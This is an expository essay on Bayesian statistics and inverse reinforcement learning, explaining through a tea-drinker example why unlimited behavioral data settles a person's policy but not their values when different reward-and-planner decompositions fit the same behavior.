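# Why data does not wash out the prior when values cannot be identified from behavior

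## The terms needed and a running example

More data will settle how a person behaves, but it will settle what they value only to the extent that different values would have led to different behavior. If two accounts of the person's values lead to exactly the same behavior, the odds between them stay where the observer's starting assumptions put them, however much data the observer collects.

The question comes up wherever people study choices to learn about preferences. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists a labor economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a file of coupon redemptions, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert drivers. Each has a record of what people did and wants to infer their preferences. Many would use Bayesian inference, which treats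 learning as the revision of probabilities. Bayesians have a reason not to worry too much about their starting assumptions, because several theorems give conditions under which people who begin with different beliefs come to agree as shared evidence grows. Inference about values often fails to meet those conditions, and explaining why requires a few terms.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability that the observer gives the hypothesis after seeing the data. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the standard formula: the posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the data. That divisor is awkward, since it averages over every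 hypothesis there is. But it is the same for all hypotheses, so anyone who writes the formula down for two of them and divides one line by the other gets rid of it:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Odds are one probability divided by another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), odds of 7 to 5 on a racehorse mean that it wins with probability 7/12 and loses with probability 5/12.

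The same entry gives a worked example with real numbers. Of the 275 million Americans alive on January 1, 2000, about 2.4 million died during that year, so the prior odds that a randomly chosen one of them died are about 1 to 114. The observer then learns that the person was at least 75. About 57% of those who died were in that age group, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2%.

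A prior washes out when the posterior becomes independent of it as data accumulate. This can happen because likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply. Suppose two observers compare the same two hypotheses, one starting at even odds and the other at 1,000 to 1 against H₁. Each of thirty observations is twice as probable under H₁ as under H₂, so the combined likelihood ratio is 2 to the power of 30, or about a billion. The first observer now holds odds of about a billion to one in favor of H₁, and the second about a million to one. Their odds still differ by a factor of a thousand because both multiplied by the same number, but both now give H₁ a probability within about a millionth of 1, so the difference no longer matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general result: however strongly the prior favors a false hypothesis (short of certainty),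 a small enough likelihood ratio will push its posterior below any chosen threshold.

In Bayes' rule, data affect the odds only through the likelihood ratio. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it, the likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence". If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A thousand more observations of the same kind would leave the odds unchanged. Of the two observers from the last paragraph, one would stay at even odds and the other at 1,000 to 1 against, and neither would have made a mistake.

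A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, but the probability of each can still change. If the data count heavily against some third hypothesis, the probabilities of these two rise by the same factor.

### Policy, reward function, planner, decomposition

A *policy* is a rule that gives a person's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. One commuter's policy might be to take the ring road when it rains and the back streets when it is dry. Another's might be to cycle on seven out of ten dry mornings. Even someone who watched a person's behavior forever could learn only their policy from it.

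A *reward function* formally represents what a person values. It assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how good the action is for that person. For the commuter, the number might go up with minutes saved and down with hills climbed.

Getting from a reward function to a policy takes some competence. Two commuters may both care only about arriving early and still take different roads, because one checks the traffic report and the other relies on a habit from before the new bridge opened. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term *planner* for a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, including forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs.

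A planner specifies what the person would do under every possible reward function, including the many they do not have. The observer sees only one output of the planner, the person's policy, and knows neither the planner nor the reward function that produced it.

A *decomposition* of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that together yield it, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair *compatible* with π. Suppose a father loses at checkers to his six-year-old every Sunday. One decomposition pairs the wish to win with a planner that is bad at checkers. Another pairs the wish to see the child win with a planner good enough to lose convincingly. If the two lead to the same moves in every position, watching more games cannot show which is right, even though they attribute opposite wishes to the father.

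Real observers have limited data and must estimate the policy first. Armstrong and Mindermann take that difficulty away by supposing that the observer knows the policy perfectly. From then on, watching the person teaches the observer nothing, since they can already predict every action. This is a useful way to think about "unlimited data" in what follows. It is the best case for anyone who hopes that behavior will settle the matter, and it leaves them with a known policy and an open choice among its decompositions. (Their proofs use policies without randomness. The tea drinker below needs the wider notion, in which a policy can give probabilities.)

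### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the reward function. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but hard for cleaning a table. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from behavior. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and show that it closely matches work econometricians had been doing for years under another name. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to infer how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The log in such a study records situations and actions but,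 as Kang stresses, never rewards. The problem is usually called *ill-posed* because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

The Bayesian version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, puts a prior on reward functions and updates it on the observed actions. This requires a likelihood, the probability of the actions given a reward function, which can't be defined without specifying how the person turns rewards into actions. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some random error. An observer who is unsure how the person plans has to average over planners, and so needs a prior on them too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without one. Every inference about what people want therefore depends on beliefs, stated or not, about how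 rational they are.

### Identifiability

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to every possible dataset of the kind considered. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses, so that data can settle it. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) gives the textbook definition for a parameter, which is identifiable if any two distinct values give different distributions of the observed data.

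Suppose two people always step onto a bathroom scale together. Their combined weight is identifiable, but not how it is split between them. We still learn something about each person from the readings, since a total of 140 kg means neither can weigh 150 kg. But once we know the total, our belief about the split is the prior conditioned on that total, and further weighings don't change it. In the Bayesian definition given by Sosa and colleagues, a quantity is nonidentifiable if the data don't change its distribution once the identifiable part is given.

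A Bayesian can always compute a posterior, whether or not the parameter is identifiable, and the posterior may well differ from the prior. Some Bayesians have concluded that identifiability is of little use to them. Dennis Lindley argued that every parameter is identifiable in a Bayesian analysis, because a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1) always yields a proper posterior. He is right that the posterior is proper, but it can still depend on the prior after unlimited data. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) likewise states that without identifiability, some uncertainty generally remains even in the limit of infinite data, unless the prior itself adds further restrictions.

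### Description length

One popular restriction of this kind is a preference for simple explanations, which requires a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The weight is usually 2 to the power of minus the length in bits, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable. This changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio.

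The length also depends on the programming language, or *description language*. Armstrong and Mindermann give the extreme case of a language designed to encode one's favorite explanation as "0" and give all the others enormously long codes. For any two languages, the lengths of the same explanation differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

### The tea drinker

A person gets tea or coffee from the office machine several times a day and, in the long run, chooses tea 80% of the time. This 80/20 split is the person's policy. We assume each choice is independent of the ones before it.

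There are two possible reward functions. In the first, the person prefers tea, so a cup of tea is worth 1 to them and a cup of coffee 0. In the second, they prefer coffee and the values are swapped. There are also two possible planners. A *reliable* person picks the drink they prefer with probability 0.8, while a *contrary* person picks it with probability 0.2. The planner includes false beliefs, so a person could be contrary simply because somebody has swapped the labels on the two buttons. If they haven't noticed, they will usually get the drink they didn't want.

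Two colleagues, Ann and Bob, watch the machine. Before the first cup, Ann gives probability 0.5 to the person preferring tea and 0.95 to the person being reliable. Bob gives 0.3 and 0.6. Both treat the two questions as independent, so learning the preference would not change their minds about the reliability, and the prior for each combination is the product of its two probabilities.

| Preference | Planner | Probability of picking tea | Ann's prior | Bob's prior |
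|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Reliable | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.18 |
| Tea | Contrary | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| Coffee | Reliable | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.42 |
| Coffee | Contrary | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.28 |

Ann and Bob see the same cups in the same order, and both update by Bayes' rule. They cannot question the person, inspect the buttons, or see the person's face at the first sip. Neither prior is unreasonable, since Ann assumes that people at a drinks machine mostly get what they want, and Bob may have used this machine before.

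## Check whether a convergence theorem covers the question

Ann and Bob start with different opinions and see the same cups, which is the situation the convergence theorems describe. Some of these theorems guarantee that an observer finds the true hypothesis, but others guarantee only that two observers end up making the same predictions. Ann and Bob will come to predict the same cups, but they need not agree on why the person drinks tea.

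### Finitely many hypotheses

The simplest theorem comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It covers an observer who gives positive prior probability to each of finitely many hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent and identically distributed, and no two hypotheses give the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as observations accumulate. Two observers who meet these conditions therefore come to agree.

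Taking logarithms in the odds form of Bayes' rule shows why:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[P(xᵢ | H₁) / P(xᵢ | H₂)]

The sum runs over the observations x₁, x₂ and so on. If H₁ is true, each term is random with the same average, which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two hypotheses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if H₁ and H₂ give the observations the same distribution, and positive otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the sum after n observations is close to n times this average. If the divergence is positive, the sum therefore grows without limit and eventually outweighs the prior odds, which contribute only a fixed number. With finitely many rivals to the true hypothesis, the same argument works against each of them.

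The argument fails if the observer gave the true hypothesis a prior of zero, because the logarithm is then minus infinity and no finite sum can offset it. It also fails if H₁ and H₂ give every observation the same probability, because every term is then zero.

### The tea drinker, with the planner known

Suppose everyone in the office knows that the person is reliable. Then only the two combinations in the table with a reliable planner remain. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each cup of coffee divides them by 4. If the person does prefer tea, the log odds rise by ln 4 80% of the time and fall by ln 4 the other 20%. The average gain is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83 nats per cup.

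A colleague who is almost sure that the person prefers coffee might put the odds on tea at 1 to 99. For the colleague to become equally sure of tea, the odds must rise to 99 to 1, which is a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. That takes 9.19 nats of evidence, or about 11 cups at the average rate. Luck still matters over eleven cups. The colleague needs to see at least seven more teas than coffees, and the chance of that is 62% after eleven cups and about 99% after thirty.

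A colleague who starts at a million to one against tea needs only about 22 cups to reach the same confidence, because the number of cups needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against tea. The person's reliability matters more. At a reliability of 0.6, the average gain is 0.2 × ln 1.5, or 0.08 nats, per cup, and the colleague who began at 1 to 99 needs about 113 cups. At 0.5, the person picks at random, so the gain is zero and observing more cups doesn't help.

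This is what people usually have in mind when they expect a prior to wash out, and here they are right to expect it.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

Most statistical models have a continuous parameter, such as the exact probability of picking tea. Considering the rivals one at a time is then not enough, because infinitely many of them lie arbitrarily close to the truth. Joseph Doob proved a very general theorem for this case in 1949 but only outlined the proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof.

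Suppose the true parameter value is drawn at random from the observer's prior, and the observations are drawn independently from the distribution for that value. Apart from technical conditions, Doob's theorem requires only that the parameter be identifiable. If it is, the posterior concentrates in ever smaller neighborhoods of the true value, for every true value in some set with prior probability 1. This is called *posterior consistency*.

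The proof uses identifiability to get from the distribution of observations to the parameter value. An endless run of observations reveals the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome, and so the whole distribution. If only one parameter value has that distribution, the distribution determines the value, and the rest of the proof shows that the posterior converges to it. If two values shared a distribution, even an endless run could not tell them apart. Newer versions of the theorem, including the one in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), still require identifiability.

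Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Suppose a sample of heights comes from two groups, but nobody recorded who belonged to which. Swapping the names "group 1" and "group 2" changes the parameter but not the distribution of heights. The proof in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) restricts the parameter space until identifiability holds, applies Doob's theorem there, and carries the result back to the original space. This loses nothing that matters, because the numbering of the groups is arbitrary. Doing the same for the tea drinker would combine "prefers tea and is reliable" with "prefers coffee and is contrary" into the single hypothesis "picks tea 80% of the time". Doob's theorem covers that hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer distinguishes a preference for tea from a preference for coffee, which is what we wanted to learn.

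The phrase "prior probability 1" also calls for some caution, because the observer's own prior determines which exceptions count as negligible. An observer who is certain of a single value satisfies the theorem but is wrong if the true value is different. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior avoids this, because the exceptions have zero volume if the parameter has finitely many dimensions and the prior density is positive everywhere. He concedes that the theorem still gives no way to tell whether any particular value is an exception.

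Doob's setting also assumes that the observations all follow the same distribution, which people's choices often don't. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) extends the theorem to observations that are independent but differently distributed, with a condition on whole infinite sequences. Each observation can slightly favor one value without the condition being met. For example, a reliable tea drinker who is becoming indifferent might pick their favorite drink with probability 0.8 the first time, then 0.65, then 0.575, with the distance from 0.5 halving each time. Each choice carries some information about their original preference, but the total is finite. Even if they choose tea every time, the odds are multiplied by less than 14, so the colleague who began at 1 to 99 never gets beyond about 1 to 7.

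Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem replaces "almost all values" with a condition on the particular truth. The prior must give positive probability to the distributions within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true one, however small. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) explain in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* that the posterior then concentrates around the true distribution of the observations, even in models with infinitely many dimensions.

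Schwartz's result is about the distribution, so drawing a conclusion about the parameter takes a further argument. This gap between the probability density and the model's parameters arises in the proofs of *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024). Bariletto and colleagues close it for models with finitely many parameters by requiring a stronger form of identifiability, in which parameter values far from the true one cannot come arbitrarily close to reproducing the true distribution. Under this condition, Schwartz's result extends to the parameter without most of the regularity conditions that statisticians have relied on since the 1970s.

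### Agreement on predictions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked instead whether two people with different priors who watch the same sequence of events will converge in their predictions, even if neither finds the truth.

The answer depends on what each of them rules out. Ann's prior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Bob's if every event that has probability zero for Bob also has probability zero for Ann. If this holds in both directions, they agree on which events are possible, though they may disagree greatly about how probable those events are. The theorem measures disagreement by the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. If Ann's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's, then Ann gives probability 1 to a *merging of opinions*, in which the distance between their predictions about the entire future,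 not just the next observation, shrinks to zero.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probability Ann's prior gave to all the observations so far to the probability Bob's prior gave them. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite, positive limit. Once it has almost stopped changing, Ann and Bob must be giving nearly the same probability to each new observation. The theorem doesn't require identifiability because it involves no parameter.

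In a simulation from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, a skeptic initially gives a coin an 11% chance of landing heads and an optimist gives it 89%. The true probability of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. The total variation distance has fallen more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because even a small disagreement about the coin's bias implies a large disagreement about its long-run frequency of heads.

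Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because the skeptic and the optimist both spread their belief smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. Their agreement follows instead from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Nielsen and Stewart point out more generally, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, that merging "with probability 1" means probability 1 under an observer's own prior. That prior may have given no weight to the actual world.

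Robert Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply to Ann and Bob because it assumes a shared prior, and their whole difficulty is that they don't have one. As Liang (2022) states it in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the theorem shows that two people with the same prior and different private information can't hold different posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge.

### Ann and Bob agree about the cups

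For predicting cups, only the person's policy matters. Ann gives the two combinations that lead to 80% tea a total prior of 0.5, and Bob gives them 0.46. So before the first cup, their probabilities for any event in the machine's future differ by at most four percentage points. Both give positive probability to both policies, so their priors over sequences of cups are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Their predictions converge quickly: after eight teas and two coffees, both put the chance that the next cup is tea within 0.0002 of 0.8. The person's true policy is one of the two they considered, so the technicality about the coin doesn't arise.

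But every cup is equally probable whether the person is a reliable tea lover or a contrary coffee lover, so Ann's odds between these two stay at 19 to 1 and Bob's at 9 to 14. If Ann and Bob bet against each other on the next cup, neither would have an edge. They could go on for years predicting the person's choices well while disagreeing about what the person wants.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about events that the observations can settle. Nielsen and Stewart's version requires the evidence to be *complete*, meaning that the sequence of observations eventually decides every event under consideration. Observing the next million cups would decide whether more of them contain tea than coffee, but not whether the person enjoys them.

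Nielsen and Stewart also give an example in which the same mechanism turns agreement into disagreement. Two people agree that a coin is fair, but one gives an unrelated claim probability 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Both give probability 1/2 to the coin and the claim "matching", meaning either heads and true or tails and false. After the coin lands heads, one gives a match probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both read the toss correctly, but it carried no information about the claim, so each had to rely on their prior. When Ann and Bob see a cup of tea, the person's reliability corresponds to the claim.

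Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, showed that a prior is consistent, meaning that it leads to the truth as data accumulate, exactly when anyone with a different prior can be sure that the two sets of predictions will merge, in a somewhat weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins's. But they assumed that each parameter value has its own distribution of observations. That assumption fails for Ann and Bob, whose predictions merge even though neither of them learns the preference.

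In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a convergence theorem for sentences in a formal language, some of which report evidence. The theorem requires the evidence to *separate* the possible worlds, meaning that for any two worlds, at least one evidence sentence is true in one and false in the other. If it does, then with probability 1 the posterior of every sentence in the language goes to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. Two observers who give probability zero to the same sentences therefore end up agreeing on every sentence, including those about unobservable causes. This conclusion is stronger than Blackwell and Dubins's, but it depends on a stronger premise. A world with a reliable tea lover and a world with a contrary coffee lover can contain the same cups in the same order, so a record of the cups doesn't separate them.

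Philosophers of science have long argued over *underdetermination*, the thesis that rival theories can fit all possible evidence equally well. If two theories disagree about something unobservable but fit all possible evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't separate the worlds they describe, so the separation condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. A Bayesian therefore can't cite convergence to answer someone who suspects underdetermination in a particular case, because they would first have to show that the evidence separates the theories, which is the point in dispute.

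### When people rule out different things

Two people can fail to converge even on predictions. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 40% of the time. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but the first gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 30%, while the second gives it probability 0. No finite run of tosses changes this, so the total variation distance between their predictions for the infinite sequence of future tosses stays at its maximum of 1.

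Nielsen and Stewart's *consensus-or-polarization law* covers the cases in between. Suppose a third colleague, Cleo, gives probability 0.9 to the two policies that Bob considers and 0.1 to the possibility, which Bob has ruled out, that the person chooses by a fair coin toss. In Nielsen and Stewart's terms, Cleo's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's to degree 0.9. By the law, Cleo must give probability 0.9 to merging with Bob and 0.1 to *polarizing*, meaning that the distance between their predictions goes to 1. She can't coherently expect the distance to settle at, say, 0.6 or to go up and down forever. The law also implies that, for people who share their evidence, absolute continuity is necessary for being sure of merging. Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rationality should require absolute continuity.

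Merging is also rare among all possible priors. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) imagine drawing two people's priors at random and letting both people watch an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very broad definition of "at random", the probability is zero that the two priors have any chance of merging, even on the next digit alone. Almost surely, one person is certain that the sequence belongs to a set that the other considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on beliefs, which they would like to take from experiments on how people behave.

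This is probably too bleak a description of actual disagreements, because analysts don't draw their priors from the space of all possible priors. Two analysts who use the same model, with prior densities that are positive everywhere, automatically meet the condition, as the skeptic and the optimist did. The result matters more for analysts who use different models, but they can often fix the problem by each giving some weight to the other's model, as Bob could do for Cleo's coin tosser.

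### When there are too many dimensions

Identifiability isn't always enough either. David Freedman showed this in 1963 with observations that can be any positive whole number, so the unknown distribution has infinitely many dimensions. The true distribution in his example is geometric with parameter 1/4, such as the number of tosses until the first heads from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. His prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of this distribution, but as the data come in, the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The prior must fail the condition in Schwartz's theorem, since otherwise the posterior would have converged to the true distribution. Her condition requires positive probability on a different kind of neighborhood, which is harder for a prior to cover than the ordinary kind.

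Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practicing Bayesians had suggested. In their main example, a statistician measures a fixed quantity many times, with errors that follow an unknown distribution. The errors are symmetric around zero, which makes the quantity identifiable. The prior for the quantity is a normal curve, and the prior for the errors is a version of the Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown distributions. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never settles. In large samples, it is too high by roughly a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. The plain average of the measurements would have converged to the truth.

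An apparently cautious change to a prior can have the same effect. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) started with a type of prior that is always consistent for whole-number data. They then mixed in a lump of probability on one particular distribution, as someone might to test that distribution as a hypothesis. The mixture can be inconsistent. Diaconis and Freedman warned that in such problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have."

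The risk of inconsistency is small when a model has few dimensions. Bariletto and colleagues found that, in models with finitely many parameters, inconsistency requires densities that oscillate ever faster in a pattern tuned to the true distribution. A modeler could hardly include such densities without already knowing that distribution. But inferences about values can have a great many dimensions, because a reward function assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner specifies behavior for every reward function.

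Still, a statistician who discovers this kind of failure can switch to a better prior. Freedman himself described priors for whole-number data that are consistent whatever the true distribution is. No such remedy exists for a lack of identification, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1 whatever the prior. (Economists have found related failures among people who are unsure how to interpret the signals they see.)

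### A checklist

Before relying on a convergence theorem in an argument about someone's values, it helps to go through the following points in order.

1. **Prediction or cause?** Write down the quantity in dispute. If it is something the observers will eventually see, such as the person's next thousand choices, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem may be enough. If it is a cause of those choices, such as a preference, agreement on predictions doesn't settle it.
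2. **What has each observer ruled out?** Look for anything that one of them gives probability zero and another takes seriously. A single excluded policy can prevent agreement even on predictions.
3. **Do different answers give different data?** Try to find two observationally equivalent hypotheses that disagree about the quantity. If there is such a pair, and an observer gives both some probability, no amount of this data will decide between them.
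4. **How large is the model?** With finitely many hypotheses, use Savage's theorem. With finitely many parameters, use Doob's, and keep its exceptions in mind. With infinitely many, check Schwartz's condition for the actual prior, and then check separately that the distribution of the data determines the quantity in dispute.
5. **How fast?** Work out the average log likelihood ratio per observation and divide it into the number of nats needed. Eleven cups of tea are easy to wait for, but a theorem about the limit is little help to someone who would need a million.

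## List the rewards and kinds of rationality that fit the same behavior

The checklist requires two hypotheses that predict the same data but differ on what the person values. Such a pair was easy to find for the tea drinker. In larger problems, it helps to search systematically by starting with an observer who knows the planner exactly, listing the rewards that still fit the behavior, and then considering an observer who knows less about the planner.

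### Rewards that fit a known planner

Many choices affect which choices come next, so an agent has to plan ahead. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much one unit of reward is worth now if it arrives one step later. The *Q-value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent acts optimally from then on.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which rewards fit the same policy for the three planners researchers use most. An *optimal* agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value), so it makes mistakes, but rarely serious ones, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A *maximum-entropy* agent maximizes its rewards plus a bonus for unpredictability,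 which also leads to exponential choice probabilities. The reliable tea drinker is Boltzmann-rational with β = ln 4.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number makes no difference to an optimal agent. It does change the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β: with doubled rewards, the tea drinker would pick tea 94% of the time instead of 80%. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing for any of the three planners, provided that the agent can't end the process early. (If it can, a large enough constant makes it worth staying on.)

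*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s), the *potential*, for every state s. Then change the reward for getting from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state when it enters and loses the potential when it leaves. These terms cancel in the total discounted reward, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Within a state, the Q-values of all actions shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, because a potential of k in every state lowers every reward by (1 − γ)k.

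Suppose an office has a desk and a kitchen, and γ is 0.9. At the desk, a person can stay or walk to the kitchen. In the kitchen, they can return to the desk with or without tea. The last column of the table uses a potential of 0 at the desk and 3 in the kitchen.

| State | Action | "Tea" reward | "Walk" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Desk | Walk to the kitchen | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 |
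| Kitchen | Return with tea | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Kitchen | Return without tea | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

Under the tea reward, the person puts up with the walk to get the tea. Under the walk reward, they enjoy the walk and get nothing from the tea, though they would hate to return without it. A round trip from the desk is worth 1.7 in both cases. Each of the three kinds of agent behaves identically under both rewards and makes each mistake equally often.

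Kang restates a theorem that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved for econometric models in 2002 and that Cao and colleagues gave for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021. The theorem covers maximum-entropy agents whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. Two such reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term, with γΦ(s′) averaged over the possible next states. Kang writes the term with the opposite sign, which gives the same family of rewards. The theorem is plausible from a count of the numbers involved. The office has two states with two actions each, so a reward function consists of four numbers, but a policy has only two free probabilities, one per state. The other two numbers are the potentials of the two states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results to continuous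 states and actions.

An observer who knows the policy can always construct one reward in this family. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability fits the behavior perfectly. For the tea drinker, the rewards would be −0.22 for tea and −1.61 for coffee. This method works whatever the person wants, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the observer has found the right reward.

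If the reward can also depend on where an action leads, there is another ambiguity, because raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another can leave the expected reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this redistribution and potential shaping, alone or combined, account for all the ambiguity for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents.

For optimal agents, the set of rewards that fit the behavior is much larger. The reward for returning without tea could be -1,000 instead of 0, and the observer wouldn't notice because an optimal person never does it. Any change to the rewards fits the behavior as long as the same actions remain optimal. Even this assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best, since otherwise the observer can't tell a tie from a preference. A perfectly rational person therefore reveals less about their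 values than someone who makes mistakes, if the observer knows how the mistakes depend on the stakes.

### Which ambiguities matter when the environment changes

This ambiguity is mostly harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward only in the office where they inferred it. Skalse and Abate show that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, every reward in the set ranks all policies in the same order there, so the observer can use any of them. For optimal agents, every reward in the set has the same best policies but may rank the others differently, which matters if the best policies are unavailable and somebody has to choose among the rest.

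But people often infer preferences to predict what happens after a change. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and then used the estimates to predict the effects of a lower tax. Denmark had hardly ever varied the tax, so past behavior under other rates was of little help.

Suppose somebody blocks the corridor, so that anyone who sets out for the kitchen ends up back at the desk. If the observer assigned a reward to each state and action, as in the table, the two columns now predict different behavior. Under the tea reward, an optimal person stays at the desk, since walking lowers their reward by 1 and no longer gets them to the kitchen. Under the walk reward, they set out again and again and receive 1.7 each time. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards equivalent under one set of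 transition probabilities can imply different behavior under another.

This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, because the shaping term in their formula depends on where the person actually ends up. Under that formula, a walk that ends at the desk gets −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, and the person stays put under both rewards. In the observer's table, the reward for walking includes the kitchen's potential whether or not the person gets there. But the observer can't rely on the original formula either, because no walk in the old office ever ended at the desk, so the data put no limit on the reward for one that does.

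Small changes in the transition probabilities can matter too. Suppose a stroll is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. Adding 1,000 to the reward for a sunny stroll and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for a rainy one leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the chance of sun rises to 51%, the same adjustment raises the expected reward by 20. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, the set contains rewards as far apart as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst case, and smaller changes require larger rewards to produce it. An observer with good reason to limit the size of the rewards can rule out the most extreme examples.

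They prove the same for a change in the discount factor. If the person in the office became much more impatient, with a γ of 0.2, a round trip under the tea reward would be worth −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, so the person would stay at the desk. Under the walk reward, the trip would still be worth 1.7.

Some predictions are safe because every reward in the set leads to them. If the employer pays a bonus worth 1 for each cup of tea, the observer can add 1 to the third row of the table in both columns. The columns still differ only by potential shaping, so they still imply the same behavior. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies classes of such predictions.

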